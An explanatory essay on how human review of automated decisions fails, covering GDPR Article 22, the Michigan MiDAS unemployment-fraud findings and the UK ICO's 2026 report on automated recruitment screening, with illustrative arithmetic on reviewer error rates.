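# How human review of automated decisions fails: people who cannot request it, and reviewers who do not help or do harm

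## The right to a human reviewer and the two ways it fails

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software produces with no meaningful human involvement. The software may apply fixed rules, such as an income limit for a benefit, or use a statistical model trained on past cases to predict which borrowers will default. Banks, employers, delivery platforms, insurers and welfare agencies all rely on such systems. They make ordinary mistakes, such as using the record of somebody with the same name or applying a rule that does not fit an unusual working life. Many laws therefore let the affected person have a human review the case, which lawyers call human intervention. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), a study of how fair people find such reviews, uses the term only when the reviewer has the competence and authority to change the output.

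The best-known right to a human reviewer is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. This right can fail before a review begins, because the affected person does not know there is anything to request or has no workable way to request it. It can also fail during the review, when the reviewer does not meaningfully examine the decision or changes a correct decision to a wrong one.

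### What Article 22 gives

PANELFIT's *Automated individual decision*, an entry in an EU-funded guide to data protection, defines such a decision as one that significantly affects a person and is based solely on automated processing of personal data to evaluate that person. In similar terms, Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, give the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting with no human intervention. Article 22 would not normally cover a film recommendation.

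The word "right" is slightly misleading here. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) explain in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* that the EU's data protection regulators read the paragraph as a ban, and most legal scholars agree. A ban binds the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data) whether or not anyone complains, whereas a right to object would not protect people who failed to notice the decision.

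The ban has three exceptions. A controller may decide by software alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the controller relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least give the person human intervention, a chance to express a view, and a way to contest the decision. Lazcoz and de Hert treat the right to contest as the main one, with the human reviewer and the chance to speak as means to it. On this view, a review does not serve its purpose if the reviewer will not hear an objection.

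Different rules apply to decisions that a statute authorises, which include many decisions about benefits and taxes. The statute must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 does not list them, and member states have filled the gap in different ways. A recital calls for human intervention in every case, but the binding text does not require it. A controller may also base an automated decision on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, only if safeguards are in place and the person has given explicit consent or the decision serves a substantial public interest laid down in law. The legal scholar Maja Brkan compared Article 22 to Swiss cheese because it has so many holes.

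The idea is older than the GDPR. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive told member states to grant people a right against decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated "certain personal aspects" of them, such as creditworthiness or performance at work (text from the legal database Better Regulation). It too had an exception for contracts. While drafting it in 1990, the European Commission worried that large institutions would make decisions based on a person's "data shadow" and leave the person without influence. In 1992 it also worried that decision-makers might give too much weight to the seemingly objective output of sophisticated software and so abdicate their own responsibility. Lazcoz and de Hert describe Article 15 as rarely enforced, poorly understood and easy to get around, and they feared the same would be true of its successor, Article 22 of the GDPR.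 Mendoza and Bygrave, in *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, found Article 22 stronger on its face than Article 15, but had doubts. Regulators have used Article 22 at least sometimes. In 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, in part because it had not given its riders the safeguards that Article 22 requires.

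The 2018 rules still apply, but their wording may change. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, included a clarification that controllers may use the exceptions even where a human could have taken the decision. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, called this a weakening of Article 22 in *The Digital Omnibus* and reported that an early compromise draft among the member states had dropped it. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus* that any line can still change until the institutions reach a deal.

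### Review before the decision and review on request

A human can review an automated decision before or after it takes effect. In prior review, the decision takes effect only once an official or employee has approved the system's output. In review on request, the output takes effect at once, and a human looks at it only if the affected person asks. The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on artificial intelligence gave an example of each: only a human should be able to reject an application for social security benefits, but software could reject a credit card application if a human could review the rejection later.

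Article 22 leads to both prior review and review on request. Because it bans only *solely* automated decisions, a controller can avoid the ban by having a person review decisions before they are made. A controller that relies on a contract or consent does not need prior review, but it must provide review on request.

The two arrangements are very different for the affected person. Under prior review, the law no longer treats the decision as automated, so the GDPR's special duties to tell people about automated decisions and the logic behind them do not apply. Lazcoz and de Hert note that people also have no individual right to be told that this reviewer exists or to have access to the reviewer. They depend entirely on how carefully the reviewer reads the file. Under review on request, it is up to the affected person to find out about the right and use it.

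Prior review also tempts a controller to rubber-stamp, which means approving a system's output without examining the case. An employee who clicks "approve" on every case costs little and, if the law counted that as human involvement, would free the company from the ban and from the duty to inform. Under the regulators' guidelines on Article 22, a controller cannot escape the ban by fabricating human involvement. The involvement has to be meaningful, which means that someone with the authority and competence to change the decision considers all the relevant data. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller* explains that, for review on request, the guidelines also require the reviewer to consider any new information the affected person supplies. This matters because that person often knows the one fact the system lacked. Courts have also had to work out what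 counts as the decision when one company computes a score and another acts on it.

Review on request has a weakness even when it works as the law intends. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist whom Lazcoz and de Hert quote, objects that it puts the burden on the affected person, and that not everyone has the same resources to mount a challenge. People who already have education, time and confidence get most of the individual attention. Binns adds that requests reveal only mistakes that hurt the affected person, since someone wrongly granted a benefit, for example, has no reason to complain. The best argument for prior review is that it can in principle catch mistakes in both directions and for everybody, provided the reviewer is good at finding them.

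### Almada's two practical limits

The legal scholar Marco Almada described both weaknesses in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), a conference paper from a year after the GDPR took effect. Almada first notes that it is unclear whether the right covers only decisions with no human involvement or every decision that automated processing effectively shapes. Even if lawyers settled this, people might still lack the information they need to exercise the right, and the human intervention might itself introduce "biases and limitations that result in undesirable outcomes".

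To request human review, people must know that a decision was made about them, which is not obvious to a job applicant who hears nothing. They must also know that software made it and that the law lets them ask for a human, and they need an address or form for the request. For the request to be useful, they also need some idea of the grounds for the decision, because "please look again" gives a busy reviewer no reason to see the file differently. Uncertainty over the scope of the right makes requests harder. In a later paper, Almada pointed out that where full and partial automation are hard to tell apart, people may not know which complaint channel applies to them, which can delay or block redress.

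Some evidence comes from social media moderation. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a survey by Sarah Myers West in which 245 users had chosen not to appeal against a platform's decision. Some said they did not know how, and others did not expect an answer. Losing a post matters less than losing a benefit, so the figure does not carry over to welfare or credit. But the users who expected no answer stayed away because of their view of the procedure's quality, not because they lacked information about it. If that is common, the two limits are connected, because reviews with a reputation for being empty will attract fewer requests. The controller may then take the low number as a sign that people are content.

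Almada's other limit concerns what happens once a human reviews the case. The most familiar problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output because a system produced it. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act describes it as "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" and says that people who oversee high-risk systems should remain aware of it. The Commission feared much the same thing in 1992. A reviewer with automation bias leaves wrong decisions in place and adds no new errors, but the organisation and the affected person may now both believe that somebody has checked.

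Reviewers can also reject correct output because they are tired, prejudiced against the kind of person in front of them, or moved by a good story. Prejudice and deference can combine in selective adherence, which means following a system's advice when it matches one's own stereotypes and ignoring it when it does not.

Human review also has limits unrelated to bias. Brkan doubts that a person can review some decisions at all. A reviewer can redo the sum when a system adds up a few facts about one applicant, but when it compares the applicant with patterns in very large datasets, the reviewer has only a fraction of the material and will struggle to justify a different answer. Levitina, in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, concludes that without continuous and rigorous assessment of how well the human control works, oversight may fail to protect people and could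 even leave them worse off. Almada would start earlier, building the means of contesting a decision into every stage of a system's life.

### A taxonomy without the affected person

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer's side in much finer detail than earlier work. It treats the human as an oracle, which in the theory of computation is an outside source of answers that a program can stop and consult. In the weakest arrangement, trivial monitoring, the human can only let the machine carry on or stop it. In endpoint action, the machine does its work and the human supplies the last step. In involved interaction, the machine and the human pass the task back and forth. Chiodo and colleagues prefer this last arrangement because each question to the human reveals something about what the machine is doing. They concede that the more the two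 sides mix, the harder it becomes to say who was responsible for the result.

They then sort the failures of such arrangements into five categories:

- failures of the machine, such as biased or erroneous outputs;
- failures of process and workflow, such as too little time or too little power for the human;
- failures at the interface between the two, such as incomprehensible outputs or poor training;
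- failures of the human, with automation bias and fatigue among them;
- outside circumstances, such as unreasonable laws or a poor safety culture.

Chiodo and colleagues describe a security check at the Melbourne Cricket Ground in April 2025. Automated scanners correctly flagged two men for a second inspection, but staff never passed a metal detector over them, and the men carried firearms into the stadium. The researchers suggest that tiredness and complacency played a part, since the scanners probably raised many false alarms and staff who had checked one harmless visitor after another may have stopped trusting them. This is close to the opposite of automation bias, and telling reviewers to trust the machine less would not have helped.

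Of the limits Almada identifies, the taxonomy deals almost entirely with the one that lies with the reviewer. It does not list the affected person's inability to request a review as a failure. The underlying model includes only a machine and a human who answers its questions, so it has no place for a third party who might never learn that a decision took place. The origin of the categories may also explain the omission. One member of the team had advised more than 25 AI start-ups on ethics between 2020 and 2022 and run workshops with three other companies. The categories grew out of those conversations, and the team then compared them with the literature. Developers often dismissed a problem as "human error" and so not theirs, and the taxonomy is a good answer to that attitude. But people who build systems rarely meet those who do not complain. A company could fix every problem it found in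 all five categories and still correct almost no wrong decisions, because hardly anyone asked it to.

### How much a right on request can correct

In a hypothetical example, an automated system makes 1,000 wrong decisions, and a human reviews a decision only if the person affected asks. Half of the people learn that they can ask, and a fifth of those 500 do. Reviewers correct 60% of the resulting 100 decisions, so 60 are corrected and 940 stand.

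None of the three rates looks scandalous alone, but multiplied together they give 6%. The organisation could truthfully announce that most requests for review succeed, but that figure covers only the people who asked, so an outsider couldn't conclude from it that the safeguard works well or that the software is terrible.

If only one rate changed at a time, the number of corrections would rise from 60 to 100 with flawless reviewers, to 120 if everybody knew about the right and the same fifth of them asked for a review, and to 300 if everyone who already knew about the right used it. With these figures, improving reviewers adds the fewest corrections. In practice, though, changing one rate would affect the others. People who learn of the right from a line at the bottom of a letter may ask less often than people who went looking for it, and many more requests could make each review more hurried.

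### When review adds errors

The chain leaves out the harm that reviewers do to correct decisions. A second illustration, again with invented rates, puts it in. Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong before review. The reviewer reverses wrong decisions at rate *s* and right ones at rate *f*. After the review, two kinds of error remain: wrong decisions that the reviewer missed, which make up *e*(1 − *s*) of the total, and right decisions that the reviewer spoiled, which make up (1 − *e*)*f*. The new error rate is therefore

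*e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose the reviewer catches 60% of wrong decisions and wrongly changes 4% of right ones. The table shows how this reviewer would affect 1,000 decisions at three starting error rates.

| Wrong before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 30 | 38 | 58 (5.8%) |
| 62.5 (6.25%) | 37.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 (6.25%) |
| 300 (30%) | 180 | 28 | 148 (14.8%) |

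Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of wrong decisions (*s* = 0.60) and spoils 4% of right ones (*f* = 0.04). If the system errs in 5% of cases and the reviewer checks every case, the error rate rises to 5.8%, because there are nineteen times as many right decisions as wrong ones. If the same reviewer sees only cases where someone requested a review, and 30% of those decisions were wrong, the error rate among them falls from 30% to 14.8%. This reviewer does net harm when the error rate among reviewed cases is below *e* = *f*/(*s* + *f*), the point where corrections and spoiled decisions cancel out, which here is 0.04/0.64, or 6.25%.

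Besides giving people a hearing, requests for review may therefore help pick out the wrong decisions. If people who received a wrong decision ask more often than people who received a correct one, mistakes will be more common among the cases the reviewer sees than among all decisions. How far this holds in any real system is an open question. People sometimes know that the facts on file are false, but they also contest correct decisions that they dislike, and Binns's objection implies that whether they ask depends partly on their confidence and spare time.

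The two illustrations can be combined. Suppose 500 of 10,000 decisions are wrong and, as in the chain, a tenth of the 500 people affected ask for review. If their 50 requests make up 30% of all requests, about 117 more come from people whose decisions were right. The reviewer corrects 30 of the wrong decisions and wrongly changes about 5 of the right ones, so the number of wrong decisions falls from 500 to about 475. Under universal prior review, the reviewer would correct 300 decisions but wrongly change 380, leaving 580 wrong, which is more than with no review.

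A slightly better reviewer would change that verdict. At an error rate of 5%, a reviewer who catches 60% of the mistakes breaks even by wrongly overturning about 3.2% of the correct decisions, so the case for or against universal review can depend on a difference of less than one percentage point in *f*. An organisation that counts only the mistakes its reviewers catch will miss this. The formula also treats every error as equally bad, which few people would accept when one error leaves a family without income and another pays somebody a month too much. It also leaves out the Commission's 1990 concern that people should have some influence over decisions about them. Someone who shares that concern may want a hearing even where it makes decisions slightly less accurate on average, but would then have to defend it to the people whose correct decisions the reviewer overturned.

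## Unemployment benefits in Michigan: fraud notices that did not reach people

If a state denies someone's unemployment claim, US federal law entitles them to a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal. In Michigan the hearing is held by an administrative law judge, who is more independent than Article 22 requires a reviewer to be. Between October 2013 and August 2015 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software to find that tens of thousands of people had committed benefit fraud. They had 30 days to appeal to a judge, but very few did.

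The software was the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The fullest account of it is in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants. The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system followed logic trees, fixed sequences of if-then rules that the agency wrote and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, coded.

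### From a wage record to a debt

Khadija Cole, one of the five, received benefits from March to the end of June 2014. Claimants reported their earnings weekly, but an employer might report only a quarterly total. The agency then divided the total evenly across the weeks, a practice the court calls income spreading. Someone who worked through April and lost the job in May would appear to have earned money in June while reporting none. The agency concluded that Cole had earned exactly $733.45 in each of the thirteen weeks from early April to late June.

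On 12 February 2015, more than seven months after Cole's last week of benefits, MiDAS issued a questionnaire about unreported wages. She had chosen electronic correspondence, so the questionnaire went to her account on the agency's website, MiWAM. According to the court, she was sent an email telling her to check the account, but Cole insists that she never received one.

The questionnaire was multiple choice. One yes-or-no question, quoted in an earlier opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. The agency did not state on the form why it suspected fraud, or that it would treat a failure to reply as proof. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had recommended putting the accusation and the sum at stake on the form. It had also recommended cutting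 back the answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as an honest mistake. Even when claimants replied and denied any intent, certain answers produced a finding of intentional fraud, and MiDAS could not judge intent.

Claimants with online accounts had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. Cole did not reply, and on 26 February MiDAS found that she had committed fraud. It listed an overpayment of $4,706, or $362 for each of the thirteen weeks, and a penalty of $18,824, four times the overpayment. A dispute over one week of vacation pay had ended in the same kind of default finding the previous October.

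After such a finding, MiDAS issued two notices with the same title and form number. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, and the other accused the claimant of misleading the agency, without explaining why it thought the error was deliberate. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment, then intercepted state and federal tax refunds. If those did not cover the debt, the agency took money directly from the claimant's wages.

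Cole's 30 days ran out at the end of March 2015. She testified that she first learned of the fraud finding around the summer of 2016, from a mailed statement of debt. She filed for bankruptcy that October and, while the case was pending, admitted fraud and agreed to a judgment against her. Her admission makes her a poor example of proven innocence, but no judge examined the thirteen identical weekly wages.

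### Two deadlines through one channel

Formally, the procedure gave people two chances to object, first in the questionnaire and then on appeal, but both depended on the same account or address. Suppose a third of online accounts are dormant. If the questionnaire and the fraud notice both go to the same account, the second chance adds almost nothing, because one person in three misses both, compared with one in nine if they were sent by unrelated routes that each failed a third of the time.

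People have little reason to log in to a benefits website after they find work, so dormant accounts were likely. MiDAS reviewed six years of past claims, according to the complaint in the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a federal appeal ruling in the same lawsuit. Teddy Broe, whose case is described in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), collected benefits in 2013. The agency ruled against him in July 2014 and eventually demanded more than $8,000. He wrote to appeal in April 2015, explaining that he no longer used the account that held the notices. The agency seized his tax refunds the next month and at first refused the appeal as late. In November it reconsidered, decided in his favour, and later returned the money.

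Mailed notices failed in a similar way. In 2014 the agency mailed a questionnaire and then an adverse decision to Michelle Davison's old address in Flint, and the decision was returned as undeliverable. She gave the agency her new address by phone that December. In January it sent a further fraud finding to the new address, but it never sent the questionnaire again. Davison says she learned of the finding only when the tax authority withheld her refund. She filed a late appeal and won in May 2017.

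Some claimants bear part of the blame. Patti Jo Cahoo, who faced a demand for $34,475, admitted that she had deleted the agency's emails and left its letters unread. Hyon Pak said he knew nothing of four fraud findings until 2016, but somebody had logged in to his account on the day they appeared, and the court later dismissed his claim. Since the agency had a record of that login, it could probably also have checked which accounts nobody was opening. It knew when a letter was returned. In either case, it could have tried another way to reach the claimant before letting the deadline pass. It had ways that worked, since its collection letters and seizures reached people.

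Claimants who found out late could appeal only if the agency accepted a late appeal for good cause, and the notices did not mention this option. According to a later opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, collections staff told callers with questions about appeals to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy forbade transfers between toll-free numbers. The head of the collections department had no power to stop a collection.

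Better delivery of the notices would not have prevented every failure. Grant Bauserman saw his notice and protested on time through the website. The hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 while the protest was unresolved. Three months later, the agency declared its findings "null and void" and accepted that he had been eligible for the benefits.

### How many findings were wrong

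The best-known figure, that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, comes from an interim review in December 2016. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) gives the agency's total of 22,427 cases, and Bridge Michigan reports that the agency confirmed fraud in 1,462 of them. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave the final count in August 2017, which put the error rate for computer-decided cases at 85%.

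| Review | Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016, interim | Computer | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017, interim | Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, final | Computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, final | Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The difference mattered to them because the penalty for fraud was two to four times the overpayment. In other cases, the agency had relied on quarterly wages that people had not earned in the weeks they claimed benefits.

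The final review covered 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. Applying the two percentages gives about 44,100 reversals, or 70%. Appeals had resolved another 4,955 cases, about 7% of all the fraud findings in the period. In terms of the previous section's chain calculation, the process failed at the request step.

These reversals are also evidence for human review. The agency's staff withdrew most of the accusations once they re-examined every case without waiting for a request, and for some people this came nearly four years too late. But when the agency reconsidered the case of Kristen Mendyk, another of the five, in October 2016, the letter with the result came back as undeliverable.

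### What staff involvement changed

In the final figures, the reversal rate was 85% for cases the computer decided alone and 44% for cases where an investigator took part. This difference does not show that investigators prevented half of the errors, because nobody assigned cases to them at random. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the investigators' cases as ones that also involved contact with the claimant. A claimant who answered could supply a fact or admit to something, whereas the logic trees treated silence as fraud. The computer-only group may therefore have included more people whom the questionnaire never reached. Investigators may also have received the more suspicious cases. If 56% of their cases were real fraud and they approved every accusation without reading it, the later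 review would still have reversed only 44%.

It is unclear which cases a human decided. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk. But the status changes in Mendyk's file are marked "batch", the label for an automatic step. They occurred within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency also revised its count of cases with staff involvement, from about 28,000 in May 2017 to 22,589 in August.

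The comparison does establish that a finding could pass through an employee's hands and still have a 44% chance of reversal. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the reversals in the May group:

- 72% came from averaging wages over a quarter, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed;
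- 15% followed from information that the agency obtained by contacting the claimant;
- 7.5% rested on information that had arrived after the original decision;
- 5% involved no overpayment at all, so there could be no fraud;
- the remaining 0.5% were cases that the hearing office had sent back.

The largest group is not really a failure of attention. Averaging was agency policy, and staff worked from the same logic trees as the software, so a careful employee who followed the rules would reach the same wrong answer. In Davison's file, employees' names stand beside every relevant step but one. Telling these employees about automation bias would have achieved little, because they lacked the authority to depart from the rule. (The 72% also needs some care. The agency reversed these cases unless an employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often slow to do, so some of the reversals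 mean only that the agency could not prove its accusation.)

CSG had proposed human review of every case. Under its plan, MiDAS would recommend a decision and an examiner would approve or reject it, but a rejection would also need a manager's approval, which would have made agreeing easier for a busy examiner. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too punitive. Given the later results, it seems the agency should have kept that reluctance as a safeguard.

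### The agency's explanation

Sharon Moffet-Massey, who directed the agency from April 2014 to January 2017, testified that automatic decisions of this kind were unprecedented and that staff had no reason to think federal rules prohibited them. She said she had known of no problems beyond "a hiccup here or there". She had the feature switched off around August 2015, after employees warned her that the system was finding fraud too often.

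In September 2015 a Department of Labor administrator wrote to Moffet-Massey that every fraud finding first required a full investigation and a chance to rebut the allegations, and that an automated system could not make the finding. Moffet-Massey replied that her staff had searched the regulations and found no such limit. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against using the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". But he also drafted the agency's defence of automatic decisions to the Department.

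### Lawsuits and compensation

A first federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, ended in a settlement in early 2017. The state agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and to review the fraud findings. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency said the resulting refunds totaled more than $20.8 million.

Refunds did not pay for the other damage. A man named Vela told Michigan Public (2022) that he had worked twelve-hour days once the deductions from his pay began. Bauserman and Broe sought damages for such losses in the state courts, where the parties argued for years over another deadline. Michigan allowed six months to bring the claim, but it was disputed whether that period began when the agency issued its findings or when it took the money, which people tend to notice. In 2017 the Court of Appeals dismissed the case as filed too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that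 the six months began with the first seizure.

That ruling allowed the lawsuit to continue but excluded most of the people affected. Bauserman had sued on 9 September 2015, so the class could include only people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). In July 2022 the Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that people could claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process. The state later settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the class at about 3,000 people, who were to receive more than the agency had wrongly taken from them. The agency's early estimate of those affected was around 40,000. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit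 Settlement* (2024) quotes the judge congratulating the lawyers on a full recovery for everyone they "were able to properly represent".

In the Cahoo case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held that the forms did not adequately inform people that they were accused of fraud. It left open how much this had harmed each claimant, and was ready to let a jury hear the claims against Moffet-Massey and Geskey. According to *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023), a divided appeals court sharply criticised the system in June 2023 but spared the agency's leaders that trial.

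### Changes up to 2026

Since August 2015 trained staff have made all fraud findings, and a later state law prohibits findings based solely on discrepancies found by a computer. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email, obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks, and not collect while an appeal was pending.

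Collection became a problem again during the pandemic, when the agency approved claims and later told people to repay the money. A court approved a settlement of about $55 million in May 2025. MIRS's *Preliminary OK Given To $55M Settlement In UIA Collection Case* reports that the settlement bars the agency from collecting until a person has exhausted every review and appeal. Since July 2026, people who cannot afford to repay have been able to apply for a hardship waiver four times a year instead of once.

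On 9 November 2026 the agency took its online system, MiWAM, permanently offline and replaced it with MiUI. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that the state wants to automate routine work so that staff have more time for complicated claims. The new letters are in plain language. *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (Daily Press, 2026) adds that some workers may receive notices about late paperwork because of downtime during the changeover or the move from fortnightly to weekly reporting. The agency has asked them to answer any questionnaire promptly and expects to excuse most of these workers after reviewing each case.

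Under the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Employment Security Act*, as amended from July 2026, the 30-day appeal period still starts on the day the agency mails the notice or serves it in person. If the notice is mailed to an old address, the period can end before the claimant learns of it. The claimant would then have to persuade the agency that there was good cause for the delay.

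## Job applicants in the United Kingdom: not knowing that software decided

In Michigan, many people missed the appeal deadline because the fraud notice never reached them. A job applicant in the United Kingdom who gets a rejection email often cannot tell from it whether a person read the application. The right to a human reviewer applies only if software decided alone, so the applicant often cannot tell whether they have that right.

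The best evidence on this problem is *Recruitment rewired*, a report of 31 March 2026 by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO concluded that many employers were probably leaving decisions to software, often without realising it. If an applicant asks whether software made the decision, an employer that hasn't realised it did will give the wrong answer, even if it answers honestly.

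### How software turns an applicant down

Employers mostly automate the early stages of hiring, before an applicant has dealt with a person. According to the *Key findings* chapter of the ICO's report, they use automation mainly for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate or early-career posts, where applicants have little experience to compare.

The first stage may consist of yes-or-no questions, called "kill questions", about matters such as the right to work in the UK or a required qualification. A wrong answer ends the application. Software may then score the CV and written application, or the applicant may play behaviour games or take psychometric tests that produce a personality profile. Some tools score written answers or interview transcripts, and some evaluate the language and tone of a video interview to predict a personality type. The recruiter decides how much weight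 to give qualities such as resourcefulness, and the tool turns the results into a "fit" score. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) explains that an employer's system may reject everyone below a set threshold before a recruiter can look at them.

Automated screening appeals to employers because it saves time. The ICO gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. At five minutes per application, one person would need about 833 hours, or 22 working weeks, to read them all.

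An applicant who has played a timed game knows that software measured something, but will find it harder to tell whether software also made the decision. The software may have rejected everyone below a certain score, or a manager may have read the answers and disliked them, and the employer can send the same email in both cases. The speed of the reply proves little, since an employer can delay an automatic rejection and a manager can reject somebody at a glance. Comparing notes with a friend who applied for the same job doesn't help either, because a person may have read only the friend's file.

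The ICO does not consider the outcome of a kill question a "decision", because the software only enforces a fixed rule and does not evaluate the person. An applicant who misreads a question about qualifications therefore has no right to a human reviewer under these provisions, although a person could spot the mistake in seconds. Outside recruitment, an agency with a system like Michigan's MiDAS might use the same reading to argue that it had automated no decisions, because much of what MiDAS did was apply rules that the agency had written in advance. The argument would be weaker where the system inferred an intention to defraud, which looks more like an evaluation.

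### What employers believed about their own managers

The ICO contacted 37 employers during 2025. It found them through web searches and case studies on the websites of more than ten companies that sell recruitment tools, according to the *Introduction* to its report. It then narrowed the list by looking for signs of automated decisions in privacy notices and on careers pages. Sixteen employers met the regulator by video, and 21 corresponded with it. Some demonstrated their tools, and the ICO also received privacy notices and risk assessments. Taking part was voluntary, and the ICO did not name the participants.

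Most of the employers thought the rules on automated decisions were unlikely to cover them, but the ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 (43%) were probably making such decisions. That share cannot be applied to British employers in general, because the regulator had looked for companies that were likely to use the tools. The employers in the sample may also be more open with applicants than average, because those whose public pages never mentioned automation were harder to find. The ICO studied procedures rather than outcomes, so it cannot say how many suitable people the software rejected.

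Many employers thought people were making their hiring decisions because they generally required a hiring manager to look at the scores on a dashboard and choose by hand who went through to the next stage. In its chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO accepts that such a process can count as human decision-making if the manager weighs up every candidate. But employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates near the bottom.

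In one of its case studies, a tool marks each applicant red, amber or green, and the manager can open everybody's answers. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but in practice starts with the green applicants, reads some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a human clicked the button.

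Two people can therefore apply for the same job on the same day and have different legal rights. A manager has weighed the successful applicant's profile and answers, while the rejected applicant has had an automated decision and is owed the safeguards that apply to it. Human attention also goes to the wrong place. Reuben Binns objected that review on request reveals only mistakes that hurt the affected person. Managers who read only the green files can find only the opposite kind of mistake. They can catch an unsuitable applicant with a high score, but they never see a good one with a low score. The employer won't discover that mistake later either, because the rejected applicant goes to work somewhere else.

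In an earlier audit, the ICO found that developers had often not designed or marketed their tools for making decisions. Customers used them that way anyway. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. Zinc sells automation to this market, which is a reason for some caution, but the figure is consistent with what the ICO saw.

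### What applicants were told

The ICO examined the information that employers gave to applicants and found some good practice. One employer made its privacy information available at several points in the process, and others included explanations in rejection emails. Much of the other information was vague or irrelevant. Some employers sent applicants to the privacy policy of the company that supplied the tool, which could not cover how that employer used the scores. The ICO saw no employer give information about its tool's accuracy.

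Three case studies in the ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* show how the right to human intervention can fail at different points. In one, an employer scored CVs and written applications. Its privacy policy listed the right but said only that screening "may be automated", so even an applicant who read the whole policy would not know whether there was an automated decision to challenge.

Another employer, which used games to decide whom to interview, had a much better privacy notice. In it, the employer disclosed that these decisions were automated and linked to an online form for requesting a human reviewer. But it never pointed applicants to the notice, so the form might receive no requests even if it worked perfectly.

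The last employer used a chatbot to interview applicants and scored the results with AI. It told applicants about the decision in a follow-up email and drew attention to their right to human intervention, which is more than most employers did. But it had no method for handling these requests and nobody ready to reply to them.

In that chapter, the ICO reports that only two employers offered a human review of the decision, as a general way to settle disputes. *Key findings* gives a more positive account, in which "many employers" had standard procedures for contesting decisions and providing human intervention. Those procedures may have been ordinary complaints channels. In either case, the employers had not set them up for automated decisions, because they did not think they were making any.

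The ICO also asked how often rejected applicants queried or contested a decision. Employers almost always said this was rare, and the ICO says its evidence cannot explain why. Some applicants may have been content with the decision, or too busy with other applications to argue. But if nobody told applicants that software had rejected them, the low number of challenges is poor evidence that the software was right.

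### How common automated decisions are

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment published with the recruitment report, cites a government survey in which 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024. The share was 10% among large businesses. The ICO infers that the true figure is low because many systems retain some human involvement.

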